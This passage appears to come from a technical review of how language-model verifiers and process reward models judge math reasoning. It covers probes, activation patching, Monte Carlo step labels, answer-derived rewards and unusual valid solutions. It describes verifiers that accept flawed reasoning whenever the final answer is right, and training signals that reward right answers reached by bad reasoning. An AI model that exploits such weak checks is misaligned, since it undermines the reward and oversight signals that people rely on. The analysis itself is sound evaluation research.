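Mistakes on code came mostly from shortcuts, while on the puzzles judges tended to adopt the proposer's view of the problem. This seems related to chain-answer agreement, since a grid can follow perfectly from the proposer's rule even when the rule is wrong.

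### Reading validity from a model's activations

Linear probes avoid the question of whether a critique is honest by looking at the model's internal computation. A language model represents each token, a word or part of a word, as a long list of numbers and updates this list in a series of layers. Researchers call the list at a given token and layer a hidden state, and the numbers in it activations. A probe is a small classifier that tries to read a single fact from a hidden state h. To predict whether a solution is valid, it computes

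P(valid) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + b))),

where w assigns a weight to each number in h and b is a constant. Researchers fit w and b on examples with known labels and then test the probe on new ones. If it succeeds, the hidden state contains the information in a simple form, but the model doesn't necessarily use it.

Sun and colleagues took the hidden state at the last token of the solution, just before the model began its evaluation. They used open-weight models and a prompt that allowed only two verdicts, and they sorted the solutions into three groups: sound solutions the model accepted, flawed ones it rejected (caught flaws) and flawed ones it accepted (missed flaws). They first trained the probe on the two groups the model had judged correctly. For GPT-oss-20B, the probe reached about 89 percent accuracy at layer 18 on held-out solutions from these groups. It classified most of the missed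 flaws as valid, so its accuracy on them was below 50 percent.

Sun and colleagues take this as evidence that a right answer can corrupt the model's representation of bad reasoning, but the below-chance result has a simpler explanation. In the training groups, the model accepted every valid solution and rejected every invalid one, so a probe could do equally well by predicting the model's verdict instead of validity. Such a probe would classify solutions with missed flaws as valid because the model was about to accept them. Training on random labels brought the probe down to chance, which shows that it wasn't fitting noise, but not whether it was predicting validity or the verdict.

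A probe trained on all three groups is a more useful test, because its training data includes examples where validity and verdict differ. For GPT-oss-20B, this probe still did little better than chance on the missed flaws. Results for the Qwen models varied, but accuracy was generally lower on missed flaws than on caught ones.

These averages hide large differences between types of flaw. The table gives the probe's detection rate for each type, with the rate for the model's own verdicts in brackets:

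| Flaw | GPT-oss-20B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circular reasoning | 97% (94%) | 96% (88%) | 98% (100%) |
| Missing premises | 66% (68%) | 68% (63%) | 78% (73%) |
| Shuffled reasoning | 84% (23%) | 84% (17%) | 93% (50%) |
| Missing reasoning | 57% (41%) | 66% (14%) | 70% (38%) |

GPT-oss-20B rejected 23 percent of the shuffled solutions, while the probe flagged 84 percent. If the held-out solutions resemble the rest, the probe must have flagged at least about 79 percent of the solutions that the model accepted, even if it also flagged every one that the model rejected. That is well above chance, so Sun and colleagues' claim that no linear probe can distinguish this model's missed flaws from valid reasoning is too strong.

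They interpret the breakdown by type as a sign that models detect shuffled and missing steps but accept the solution anyway. This fits the critique in which GPT-5.4 pointed out the scrambled order but still accepted the solution. For missing premises, the probe does about as well as the verdict, so they think the models fail to detect the flaw.

But the probe may have learned to detect scrambling rather than invalidity. A hidden state can encode the difference between a scrambled solution and an ordered one without the model treating scrambling as a fault. The detection rates are also hard to interpret without the probe's false alarm rate on sound solutions, since a probe biased toward "invalid" would score well when tested only on flawed ones.

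### How the reading changes during the critique

Sun and colleagues also used probes at ten evenly spaced points while the model wrote its reasoning, again training them only on cases where the verdict was right. For GPT-oss-20B, the estimated probability that the solution was valid stayed near 1 for sound solutions the model accepted and near 0 for flawed solutions it rejected. For flawed solutions it accepted, the estimate started at about 0.5 and rose to more than 0.8 just before the verdict. The Qwen models generally showed the same pattern.

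The climb is consistent with a model that finds the right answer but gradually reasons its way to accepting the flawed solution. However, a probe that tracks the coming verdict must end high here, because missed flaws are by definition solutions the model accepted, and it had almost finished reasoning by the last reading.

The starting reading of 0.5 is more informative. It suggests that the model hadn't yet classified these solutions when it began to write, whereas it seems to have classified the others almost at once. The probe can't show what then determined its judgment. The model may have relied on the right answer, or it may have looked for an error and failed to find one.

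### Replacing the answer inside the model

Sun and colleagues used activation patching to test whether the answer itself makes a difference. Researchers using this technique run a model on two inputs that differ in one respect, save hidden states from one run and paste them into the other. If the output changes, it depended on something in those states.

They started from missed flaws whose answer was a whole number N and made a copy of each with the same chain but the answer N + 1. In Jake's solution, for example, the 19 on the last line would become 20. They ran the model on the copy and saved its hidden states at the position of the answer. Then they ran it on the original, replaced the hidden states at that position with the saved ones, and let the model write its evaluation. The text still contained the right answer, but the model processed that position as if it held the wrong one.

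The table shows how often the verdict flipped from "correct" to "incorrect" when they edited the answer in the text, patched all layers, or patched only the layer where the probe had worked best:

| Model | Answer edited in the text | All layers patched | One layer patched |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-oss-20B | 69.8% | 55.6% | 14.2% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 80.5% | 80.5% | 47.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 50.5% | 52.2% | 27.6% |
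| Qwen3-235B | 87.3% | 85.6% | 44.1% |

Patching all layers shows little more than editing the text does. The model can access the final answer only through the hidden states at its position, so replacing all of them is much the same as editing the answer, and the two columns are close for every model except GPT-oss-20B. Patching a single layer gives a more specific result. It flipped up to 47 percent of verdicts even though the layers below the patch still carried the original answer, so the verdict depends in part on how that one layer represents the answer.

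Patching all layers also changed the probe readings, which started higher than for the unpatched missed flaws and then fell quickly toward the level of caught flaws as the model wrote. The verifiers used much the same workflows as before, but they endorsed and rationalised less and rejected more.

### What the flips prove

The experiment changed only the final answer, so it shows that the answer has a causal effect on the verdict. This is stronger evidence than the critiques or the probes can give. But it doesn't show that a right answer stops the verifier from detecting the flaw, because any competent verifier should reject the solution once its answer is changed to N + 1, which is wrong. A verifier that reads all of Jake's steps and detects the flaw in their order, but doesn't penalize it, would accept the solution with the answer 19 and reject it with 20. A verifier that never read the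 steps would do the same.

A rise in strict rejections does not necessarily mean that the model reads the steps better, as one of the published critiques shows. The task is to simplify 7a³(3a² − a) − 8a(2a − 4), and the solution cites an "Axiom of Distributional Necessity" instead of multiplying anything out. GPT-oss-20B accepted it as verbose but essentially correct. After patching, the model expanded the brackets and rejected the solution for having a coefficient of 22 instead of 21. This counts as a strict rejection, but the quoted part of the critique objects only to the coefficient and not to the empty argument.

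The edit also makes the answer both wrong and inconsistent with the chain. Jake's solution still contains 52 − 33 = 19, but its last line now gives 20. A verifier that solves the problem itself would reject the 20, and so would one that only checks whether the answer matches the chain. Some of the flips may therefore reflect this mismatch instead of the correctness of the answer, which is what Sun and colleagues set out to test.

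Their breakdown by type of flaw helps a little. It covers three models, and these are the flip rates for each type, rounded to whole percentages:

| Flaw | GPT-oss-20B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circular reasoning | 67% | 44% | too few cases |
| Missing premises | 48% | 60% | 40% |
| Shuffled reasoning | 53% | 48% | 45% |
| Missing reasoning | 61% | 55% | 46% |

The verifier can't solve the items with missing premises from the problem alone, yet 40 to 60 percent of its verdicts on them flipped, about as many as for the other flaws. Unless the verifier had memorized the original problems, it was checking whether the answer agreed with the rest of the solution, which probably explains many of these flips.

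Circular solutions suggest the opposite when they contain no working that could contradict the new answer. In the algebra example, the verifier found the wrong coefficient by doing the expansion itself. But these flip rates are rough because the models had missed few circular solutions, about 30 for Qwen3-4B and 16 for GPT-oss-20B. Sun and colleagues found no significant differences between the types of flaw, but the groups were small enough that real differences could easily have been missed.

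A cleaner test would carry N + 1 through the whole chain, as Taşaltı and colleagues did in their audit. If the verdicts then flipped less often than when only the last line changed, the mismatch would explain the difference. Patching the answers of sound solutions in the same way would also show how many flips a wrong last line causes when there is no flaw to overlook.

Answer matching of either kind also leaves some verdicts unexplained. When the answer in the text was changed to N + 1, Qwen3-4B still accepted about half of the solutions and GPT-oss-20B about 30 percent. These solutions had flawed reasoning, a wrong answer and often a visible mismatch between the two. In one of them, firefighters have raised $2,100 of a $6,300 goal in three hours, and the solution asserts in grand language that they need nine hours in total. When the answer was changed from 9 to 10, GPT-oss-20B wrote that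 the explanation was unclear but the answer was correct, and accepted the solution.

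## Step-scoring models trained from final answers

Most of the verifiers discussed so far are general language models prompted to judge a solution. Developers train a process reward model (PRM) to score individual steps, which should make it less prone to answer matching. But many developers derive the step labels from final answers, so the model partly learns to predict whether the answer will be right.

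### From answer labels to step labels

*R-PRM* (2025) traces outcome reward models (ORMs) to Cobbe and colleagues, who in 2021 scored whole solutions by whether they reached the correct answer. Uesato and colleagues (2022) compared feedback on outcomes with feedback on the process. Lightman and colleagues (2023) created the PRM800K dataset by having people label the individual steps of solutions to MATH problems.

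Human step labels are scarce and expensive, so researchers looked for ways to generate step labels automatically. *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (2026) contrasts PRM800K, which uses human labels, with Math-Shepherd, which estimates labels by letting a model finish the solution, and OmegaPRM, which refines such estimates. It warns that the labels still need auditing in all three cases.

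### How a Monte Carlo label works

To label step t of a solution, a language model receives the problem and the solution up to that step and writes N independent continuations. The step's score is

m = (continuations that reach the reference answer) / N.

This is a Monte Carlo estimate, meaning one based on random samples. A soft label is m, and a hard label is 1 if at least one continuation reaches the answer and 0 otherwise. No person or model has to judge whether the step is valid.

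Suppose a problem asks for the area of a rectangle with a perimeter of 30 and a length of 9. The width is 15 − 9 = 6, so the area is 54. A solution begins with the invalid step "the width is 30 − 9 = 21". In seven of eight continuations, the solver checks this width against the perimeter, corrects it to 6 and gets 54. In the other, it multiplies 9 by 21 and gets 189. The invalid step therefore scores 7/8, or 0.875.

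A valid step can score low when the solver continuing from it is weak. Suppose a solution for the last two digits of 7²⁰²⁶ correctly observes that 7⁴ = 2401, so the last two digits repeat every four powers. The solver then only has to find that 2026 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 4, which gives 49. If it reaches 49 in only one of eight continuations, the step scores 0.125.

Hard labels would mark both steps as correct, which is wrong for the rectangle. They can also mark the valid step as an error: if the weak solver has a one-in-eight chance of success on each attempt, all eight attempts fail 34 percent of the time. An invalid step from which a solver recovers one time in five still gets a positive label 83 percent of the time.

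The score therefore measures how likely a particular solver is to finish with the right answer from that point. Researchers call a model that predicts this a value model. It is useful for deciding which partial solution to continue, but it doesn't check whether the steps are correct.

Once a solution has stated its answer, a continuation normally has nothing left to add, so the last step is labeled 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, the same label an ORM would get. Solutions with flawed reasoning but a correct answer also tend to get positive labels on every step, since the solver has already shown that it can reach the right answer despite the flaw.

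### Monte Carlo, model and human labels compared

In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) compared PRMs trained on different labels. For the Monte Carlo labels, Qwen mathematics models wrote solutions and then continued them eight times from each step. For comparison, another model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, judged each step of the same solutions. The researchers also trained PRMs on the public Math-Shepherd and PRM800K datasets.

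They evaluated each PRM in two ways. For best-of-8 selection, they measured how often the solution the PRM chose had the right answer, averaged over seven benchmarks. On *ProcessBench*, they measured how often the PRM located the first error in a flawed solution and how often it accepted a sound one. The score for each dataset is the harmonic mean of these two rates, so it is low if either rate is low.

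| Step labels | Training samples | Best-of-8 accuracy | *ProcessBench* score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo (Math-Shepherd) | 440,000 | 64.3% | 28.9 |
| Monte Carlo (their own) | 860,000 | 65.9% | 40.1 |
| Model judge | 860,000 | 65.3% | 46.5 |
| Human (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 64.9% | 56.5 |

The human labels produced the best error detection, even though their dataset was the smallest and covered only MATH problems. The two middle rows give the cleanest comparison because only the labels differ. The human-labelled data contain different solutions, which could account for some of their advantage.

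The four models differ little in best-of-8 accuracy. Zhang and colleagues say that the model trained on human labels did worst, but the PRM trained on Math-Shepherd scored slightly lower. None of the four did better than taking the most common answer among the eight solutions, which was right 66.2 percent of the time.

On Omni-MATH, the hardest part of *ProcessBench*, the PRM trained on their own Monte Carlo labels located the first error in 12.1 percent of the flawed solutions and accepted only 54.4 percent of the sound ones. The PRM trained on human labels located the first error in 29.8 percent and accepted 86.3 percent. Monte Carlo labels therefore seem to cause both kinds of mistake shown in the worked examples. One would expect them to lead a PRM to reject sound solutions when the solver often fails to finish a hard problem.

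Zhang and colleagues then kept only the solutions for which the Monte Carlo labels and the model judge agreed on where the error was. This discarded about 60 percent of the data, but a PRM trained on the rest did much better on *ProcessBench* than one trained on all the Monte Carlo labels and about as well as one trained on all the judge's labels. They released two PRMs trained with the same filter, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B.

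They also tried stricter hard labels, which count a step as correct only if more than one continuation succeeds. Both measures got worse as the threshold rose. A strict threshold would catch more invalid steps like the one in the rectangle problem, but it would also mark many valid steps on hard problems as errors, and this apparently hurt more than catching the invalid steps helped.

### PRMs on solutions with right answers

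A low *ProcessBench* score could mean that a PRM is bad at finding errors of any kind. To see whether a right answer makes errors harder for it to find, one has to compare flawed solutions that end in right and in wrong answers. Zhang and colleagues report how often each PRM located the first error in flawed-but-correct solutions, and how often it did so in all flawed solutions. The rate for wrong answers follows from these two figures, since nearly every solution with a wrong answer in *ProcessBench* contains an error. These are the results for the MATH problems:

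| PRM | Source of step labels | Error located, wrong answer | Error located, right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Math-Shepherd | Monte Carlo | 21% | 10% |
| RLHFlow-PRM-Mistral-8B | Monte Carlo | 23% | 14% |
| EurusPRM-Stage2 | derived from answer labels | 38% | 28% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | human | 48% | 50% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | Monte Carlo, filtered with a judge | 68% | 68% |
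| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | Monte Carlo, filtered with a judge | 74% | 77% |

The PRMs trained from final answers found fewer errors when the answer was right. Those trained on human or filtered labels did about equally well whether the answer was right or wrong. Zhang and colleagues trained the Math-Shepherd and PRM800K versions from the same base model, so the base model can't explain why only the Math-Shepherd version did worse on right answers. Errors behind right answers are also unlikely to be harder to spot on these problems, because the PRM trained on human labels detected them about as well as errors behind wrong answers.

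The evidence is weaker on harder problems. On OlympiadBench, the human-labelled PRM located 37 percent of first errors when the final answer was wrong and 32 percent when it was right. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B located 58 and 48 percent. On Omni-MATH, most of the PRMs in the table showed little difference between the two cases. The MATH comparison also includes only 94 solutions with a correct final answer but flawed reasoning, so gaps of a few points mean little.

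The PRMs' overall performance is clearer. *ProcessBench* has 521 solutions across its four datasets that contain an error but reach the correct final answer. The Math-Shepherd version located the first error in about 4 percent of them, the human-labelled version in 33 percent, and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B in 66 percent. These rates pool all 521 solutions, whereas Zhang and colleagues average the four datasets equally, which gives a lot of weight to the seven solutions from GSM8K.

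### Low scores on the final step

When a verifier judges a solution by its lowest step score, it matters which step scores lowest. Zhang and colleagues checked this in the solutions from their best-of-8 test. For four PRMs (EurusPRM-Stage1, EurusPRM-Stage2, Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B and Skywork-PRM-7B), the lowest score was on the final step, which usually contains the answer, in more than 40 percent of solutions. The proportion was much lower for the two PRMs trained on filtered labels.

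Zhang and colleagues interpret this as a shift from judging the process to judging the outcome. But a PRM trained on Monte Carlo labels could behave this way without departing from its training. Even a perfect value model would often give its lowest score at the end of a solution with a wrong answer, because until then the solver might still have recovered.

They also report that PRMs trained on Monte Carlo labels select answers better when they use only the last step's score, whereas the minimum or product of the scores works better with human or judge labels. This makes sense if the last score effectively predicts whether the answer is correct. But in the detailed results for three published PRMs trained on Monte Carlo labels, one from Math-Shepherd and two from RLHFlow, the product did slightly better than the last score for each model. Their average best-of-8 accuracies with the last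 score were between 63.1 and 64.1 percent.

### How best-of-N selection rewards answer prediction

Developers have mostly evaluated PRMs by best-of-N accuracy, which counts only the final answer of the chosen solution. Suppose a model writes eight solutions to a problem and three reach the right answer, all by bad reasoning. A perfect step checker gives all eight low scores, so it chooses more or less at random and has a three-in-eight chance of being right. A PRM that is good at predicting whether answers are correct picks one of the three and gets full credit. A developer who chooses among versions of a PRM by best-of-N accuracy will therefore tend to keep the better answer predictor.

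Best-of-N accuracy is a poor measure of how well a model checks steps. Qwen2.5-Math-RM-72B, an ORM, and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, a PRM, had best-of-8 accuracies of 68.9 and 69.3 percent, but their *ProcessBench* scores were 38.9 and 78.3. With 64 samples per problem, on a somewhat different set of benchmarks, the ORM had slightly higher accuracy.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that optimising for best-of-N has made existing PRMs behave more like ORMs. They didn't test this by training PRMs to do better on best-of-N and tracking how their scores changed. Answer-derived labels alone could have produced the same behaviour, and many of the PRMs they examined were trained on such labels by developers who also cared about best-of-N.

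### Answer labels on yes/no questions

Answer labels should be more harmful when bad reasoning often leads to the right answer. Kawabata and Sugawara (2024), in *Rationale-Aware Answer Verification by Pairwise Self-Evaluation*, studied such a case outside mathematics using StrategyQA, a set of yes/no questions that require combining several facts. Llama-2 7B, a small open model from 2023, gave the right answer 59 percent of the time. GPT-4, given the relevant facts for each question, found valid reasoning in only 19 percent of the solutions with right answers.

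About 11 percent of all solutions therefore used valid reasoning. If valid reasoning always led to the right answer, invalid reasoning did so about 54 percent of the time, little better than a coin toss. In an ORM's training data drawn from these solutions, most of those labelled correct would contain invalid reasoning.

Kawabata and Sugawara trained three verifiers, also based on Llama-2 7B, on equally large datasets. All of them used solutions with wrong answers as negative examples, but the positive examples differed:

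- **Low quality:** incorrect solutions with the final answer changed to the right one.
- **Baseline:** solutions with right answers, whatever the reasoning.
- **High quality:** solutions with right answers and reasoning that GPT-4 had approved.

For each test question, the verifier chose among five solutions. One had a right answer and valid reasoning, two had right answers but invalid reasoning, and two had wrong answers and invalid reasoning. The verifier trained on low-quality examples picked the valid solution about as often as chance, which is 20 percent. The one trained on high-quality examples did significantly better than the baseline. As Kawabata and Sugawara replaced the baseline examples with high-quality ones in steps of 10 percent, the verifier chose the valid solution more often, but how often it chose a right answer barely changed.

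That is good evidence that labels affect whether a verifier distinguishes valid from invalid reasoning, because the type of model and the amount of data stayed the same. The share of right answers did not change, so someone who measured only answer accuracy could miss the improvement.

They then tried to get better positive examples without GPT-4. In their method, called REPS, Llama-2 7B compares eight right-answer solutions in a knockout tournament, and the winner becomes a positive example. They tested it on StrategyQA, on science questions from ARC-Challenge and on reading-comprehension questions from DROP. These are the shares of questions for which the verifier chose the valid solution:

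| Dataset | Answer labels | REPS |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 38.9% | 53.1% |
| DROP | 36.0% | 40.9% |
| StrategyQA | 30.1% | 39.0% |

A verifier that recognised every right answer but ignored the reasoning would pick the valid solution out of three by chance, 33 percent of the time. The verifiers trained on answer labels all score close to that. With REPS, the verifier scores well above 33 percent on ARC-Challenge, but its results on DROP and StrategyQA remain modest. Adding more candidates and comparisons made the verifier worse, and the tournament increasingly selected long solutions.

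GPT-4 approved the high-quality training examples and also decided which test solutions were valid, so the verifier may have partly learned GPT-4's preferences. On a sample of 100 solutions, GPT-4 agreed with human annotators reasonably well (a Cohen's kappa of 0.62, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). The results also come from one small model, trained on fewer than 2,000 examples in the main StrategyQA experiment, and it isn't known how far they apply to larger models.

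### PRMs on VAIR

The training labels are one possible explanation for how dedicated judges perform on VAIR. Sun and colleagues tested three PRMs on it. Two are the Qwen PRMs trained on filtered labels, and these reject a solution if any step scores below 0.5. The third, GenPRM-7B, writes a check of each paragraph before giving its verdict. Sun and colleagues also tested Jev, which isn't a PRM and grades the whole solution from 0 to 3.

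The four models caught 41.6 to 67.8 percent of the flawed VAIR solutions. When the answer was also wrong, they caught 69.5 to 93.8 percent. They accepted 79.3 to 89.8 percent of the sound solutions.

Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B caught 67.8 percent of the VAIR flaws but rejected 20.7 percent of the sound solutions. The difference of 47 points is about the same as GPT-5's. It caught 91 percent of the circular solutions and only 49 percent of those with a missing step. All four models caught between 18 and 49 percent of the solutions with a missing step.

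A PRM that scores each step using only the text up to that point can't base its score on a final answer that comes later. Sun and colleagues tracked the lowest score so far as the PRMs moved through each solution. For solutions with wrong answers, it fell below 0.5 on average before the midpoint, so the PRMs were often responding to something in the steps. For the VAIR flaws the PRMs missed, it stayed above 0.8 to the end. Missing a flaw means accepting the solution, so the lowest score had to stay above 0.5, but staying above 0.8 suggests high confidence rather than borderline acceptance.

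If the final answer isn't yet visible, either the answer bias entered during training or something else caused the misses. Sun and colleagues suggest an explanation of each kind. A solver that continues from a solution with a missing or misplaced step can often fill the gap and reach the right answer, so Monte Carlo labelling would mark the faulty step as correct. The other explanation doesn't involve answers: a PRM may give too little weight to earlier text, and so pass a step that looks fine on its own even if nothing before it supports it.

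They present both as conjectures. The Monte Carlo explanation is harder to apply to the two Qwen PRMs, because their training data included a solution only if a model judge agreed with the Monte Carlo labels about the error. The judge would also have had to miss the gap, which is plausible given how often general models do. Solutions with deleted or scrambled steps may also have been rare in the training data. Running VAIR on a PRM trained only on human labels, such as the PRM800K version, would help separate these explanations.

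### Scoring a solution without its problem

Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, approached the question from the other side and removed the problem. They had reward models choose among several solutions to each problem in four mathematics benchmarks, with the problem present, absent or replaced with a different one. The Skywork models chose among 16 solutions by a 7-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model, and the Llama models among 8 by a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. The table gives the average share of right answers:

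| Reward model | No selection | Problem shown | Problem removed | Wrong problem shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork PRM, 1.5B | 64.4% | 66.5% | 66.1% | 65.4% |
| Skywork PRM, 7B | 64.4% | 67.4% | 67.2% | 64.7% |
| Llama ORM, 8B | 24.8% | 35.2% | 32.2% | 24.0% |
| Llama PRM, 8B | 24.8% | 33.0% | 31.1% | 23.2% |

Without the problem, all four models kept most of the accuracy gained through selection. The smaller Skywork model fell from 66.5 to 66.1, keeping about 80 percent of its 2.1-point gain, and the larger one kept about 93 percent. The Llama models lost 3.0 and 1.9 points and kept between 70 and 80 percent.

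This is hard to reconcile with independent solving. A verifier can't solve a problem it doesn't have unless it reconstructs the problem from the solution, which is sometimes possible because many solutions repeat the given facts. Checking whether the chain agrees with the answer requires only the solution, so removing the problem should make little difference. Chain-answer agreement also explains why the smaller Skywork model's accuracy fell to 64.6 percent when Xu and colleagues kept the problem but removed the last half of each solution, including the answer, which left nothing to compare the chain with.

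Step checking could also work without the problem, at least in part. A careful reader can spot the error in 12 + 13 = 26 without knowing the question, or notice that a line contradicts an earlier one. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence against independent solving than for chain-answer agreement. It also measures only how well the models select right answers, not whether they would accept a flawed derivation of one.

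The reward models did use the problem when they had it. Their scores changed more when Xu and colleagues attached the wrong problem than when they removed it, and on GSM8K the scores changed most when they replaced the numbers in the problem with random ones. A good verifier should react to a wrong problem or random numbers, because the solution no longer answers the question. Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models judge consistency instead of understanding the problem. The results support the claim about consistency, but comparing the solution with the numbers in the problem is part of what a step checker should do.

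### Whether reinforcement learning causes the bias

None of these experiments shows why general reasoning models match answers. Sun and colleagues attribute the weakness they found in these models to reinforcement learning that rewards right answers. Their explanation is plausible, because this training strongly rewards finding the answer but does not directly reward judging somebody else's steps.

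Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, describe a common algorithm, GRPO, that makes the incentive concrete. It samples a group of solutions to the same problem and compares each solution's reward r with the rest of the group:

A = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation.

A positive value of A makes the solution more likely in future, and a negative value makes it less likely. If five of eight solutions have the right answer and each of these earns a reward of 1, all five get A ≈ 0.77 and the other three get A ≈ −1.29. A solution that reaches the right answer through flawed reasoning gets the same 0.77 as a sound one. During such training, a model may also learn to check its work by recomputing the answer, since this often improves the reward. It may then do the same when it grades solutions.

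But this describes how a model learns to write solutions, and none of these studies tested whether it also affects grading. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't investigate training objectives. The newer models they tested also do better on VAIR than o1, although reinforcement learning has remained central to reasoning models. They suspect that some developers have improved how their models evaluate reasoning, which could hide a harmful effect of answer rewards.

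A verifier can also learn to ignore reasoning without reinforcement learning. Kawabata and Sugawara trained theirs by ordinary classification, and the labels were enough to cause the problem. A general model could learn to do something similar from any training data in which right answers usually come with good arguments. To test the claim about reinforcement learning, researchers would have to train copies of one base model with and without answer rewards, then compare how often each accepts flawed solutions when the final answer is right and when it is wrong.

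## Unusual valid solutions and problems without a final answer

A verifier that compares a solution with the one it would have written may reject a valid derivation because the steps differ. Unusual but valid solutions test for this mistake. Proofs and other open-ended problems often have no short answer to match, so they test whether a verifier can judge a solution without one.

### Linear equations solved the long way

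In *Beyond the Answer Key*, Mazdarani and Toxtli (2026) had three open-weight reasoning models grade solutions to equations of the form ax + b = cx + d. For 4x + 7 = 2x − 5, the usual solution has the steps 2x + 7 = −5, 2x = −12 and x = −6. The unusual one starts by doubling both sides, which is unnecessary but valid, and has the steps 8x + 14 = 4x − 10, 4x = −24 and x = −6.

The six kinds of detour are adding a term to both sides, moving terms to the right side, multiplying by a constant, dividing by a constant, multiplying by an expression that contains x, and squaring both sides. The last two can introduce false solutions, so the written solution must check each candidate in the original equation.

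Each solution is valid, contains an error that leads to a wrong answer (2x = −10, so x = −5), or contains an error but still ends in the right answer (2x = −10, so x = −6). A program using exact arithmetic assigned the labels, so they aren't open to the disputes about missing steps that complicate VAIR. The models had to report whether the answer was right, whether the whole solution was valid, and the first invalid step, if any.

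The table shows how the results changed from 1,080 usual solutions to 1,080 unusual ones, with the three types equally represented in each set:

| Model | Valid solutions accepted | Flawed, wrong answer: rejected | Flawed, right answer: rejected | First error reported correctly, all solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 98% → 24% | 98% → 72% | 98% → 72% | 98% → 24% |
| Qwen3-14B | 94% → 16% | 83% → 68% | 83% → 74% | 86% → 14% |
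| Phi-4-Reasoning | 92% → 15% | 98% → 91% | 98% → 84% | 96% → 20% |

The models checked the steps well on the usual solutions. GPT-OSS-20B located the first error in 98 percent of the flawed solutions that had correct answers, which it couldn't have done by comparing answers.

The models lost nearly all ability to tell valid solutions from flawed ones when the solutions were unusual. GPT-OSS-20B rejected 72 percent of the flawed solutions but also 76 percent of the valid ones. A verifier that rejected everything would be right 67 percent of the time, while the three models were right only 53 to 63 percent of the time.

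Only a third of the unusual solutions involve squaring or multiplying by an expression with x, which are delicate operations that a cautious grader might object to. Even if GPT-OSS-20B rejected every valid solution of these two kinds, it must also have rejected about 63 percent of the valid solutions with simpler detours.

### Expected solution or unfamiliar steps?

Mazdarani and Toxtli call this weakness template sensitivity and suggest that the models often mistake the first unfamiliar transformation for an error. The experiment supports this, but it doesn't show that the models compared each solution with an expected one. A model might work out the usual solution and reject anything that departs from it. Or it might reject a doubled equation just because it has rarely seen one in a correct solution. Both explanations predict the same rejections here, since the usual solution is presumably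 also the one the models would write.

One way to separate the two explanations would be to prompt a verifier to solve each equation by one of two equally rare routes, then have it grade solutions that follow either route. If it compares solutions with its own, it should accept those that follow the route it has just taken more often. If it only penalises unfamiliar steps, it should reject both kinds about equally often.

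The results show that these models weren't simply matching answers. Every valid solution had the right answer, but Qwen3-14B accepted only 16 percent of the unusual ones, even though it recognised the answer as right in 90 percent of them. An unusual derivation could also lead a model to misjudge a right answer. Among flawed solutions that ended in the right answer, Phi-4-Reasoning recognised the answer as right in 99 percent of the usual ones and 57 percent of the unusual ones, although it could have checked the answer by substituting it into the equation.

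Some rejections may also be due to combined steps. In the published example, the solution goes from 8x + 14 = 4x − 10 to 4x = −24 in one line, which takes two subtractions, and a strict grader might call that a gap. It would be odd for GPT-OSS-20B to be so strict, though, as it let most of the missing steps in VAIR pass.

### Fine-tuning and majority voting

Mazdarani and Toxtli then trained the models on new equations with both usual and unusual solutions. The standard version used 27,000 examples. The other used 4,000 examples whose explanations Gemini 3 Flash had rewritten. These are the verdicts on unusual solutions:

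| Model | Training | Valid accepted | Flawed, wrong answer: rejected | Flawed, right answer: rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | standard | 23.1% | 92.8% | 92.2% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | rewritten explanations | 94.7% | 79.4% | 56.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | standard | 57.5% | 88.1% | 88.1% |
| Qwen3-14B | rewritten explanations | 85.6% | 29.4% | 10.6% |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | standard | 97.5% | 34.7% | 50.8% |
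| Phi-4-Reasoning | rewritten explanations | 93.6% | 96.9% | 99.7% |

Phi-4-Reasoning learned the task almost perfectly from the rewritten explanations, and its accuracy on the usual solutions also rose slightly. The same training made Qwen3-14B accept nearly everything, including 89 percent of the flawed solutions with right answers, and its accuracy on the usual solutions fell from 86 to 56 percent. Training can fix the problem, but it can also replace one bias with the opposite one. The test used the same six detours as the training data, so even Phi-4-Reasoning may have learned to recognise those six instead of checking steps in general.

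As a remedy, majority voting takes fewer resources, but it can make a poor verifier less accurate. If each verdict is right 40 percent of the time, the majority of seven independent verdicts is right only 29 percent of the time.

Mazdarani and Toxtli found that voting helped in some cases and hurt in others. With seven votes, the standard-trained Qwen3-14B's accuracy in reporting the first error in unusual solutions rose from 45 to 82 percent. The untrained GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy in judging whole solutions fell from 54 to 31 percent.

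Some of these changes are too large for voting alone to explain. In usual solutions with an error but a right answer, the untrained Phi-4-Reasoning recognised the answer as right 99 percent of the time in a single run but 7 percent with voting. Each question had its own vote, so the results could also contradict each other. GPT-OSS-20B rejected 81 percent of the valid unusual solutions by vote, yet reported no invalid step in 96 percent of them. Unlike the single runs, the voting runs used random sampling, and something else in the set-up may also have differed.

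### Proofs by frontier models

Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested verifiers on much harder material in *Hard2Verify*. They took 80 problems from recent competitions, including the International Mathematical Olympiad and the Putnam, an American university contest. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the solutions, and the researchers kept 200 of them. Nearly four fifths of these answer open-ended questions, so a verifier usually can't rely on having the right final answer.

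This doesn't rule out every shortcut. When a problem asks for a proof of a given statement, a flawed proof reaches the same conclusion as a sound one. A verifier that accepts weak arguments for true conclusions could therefore accept the flawed proof.

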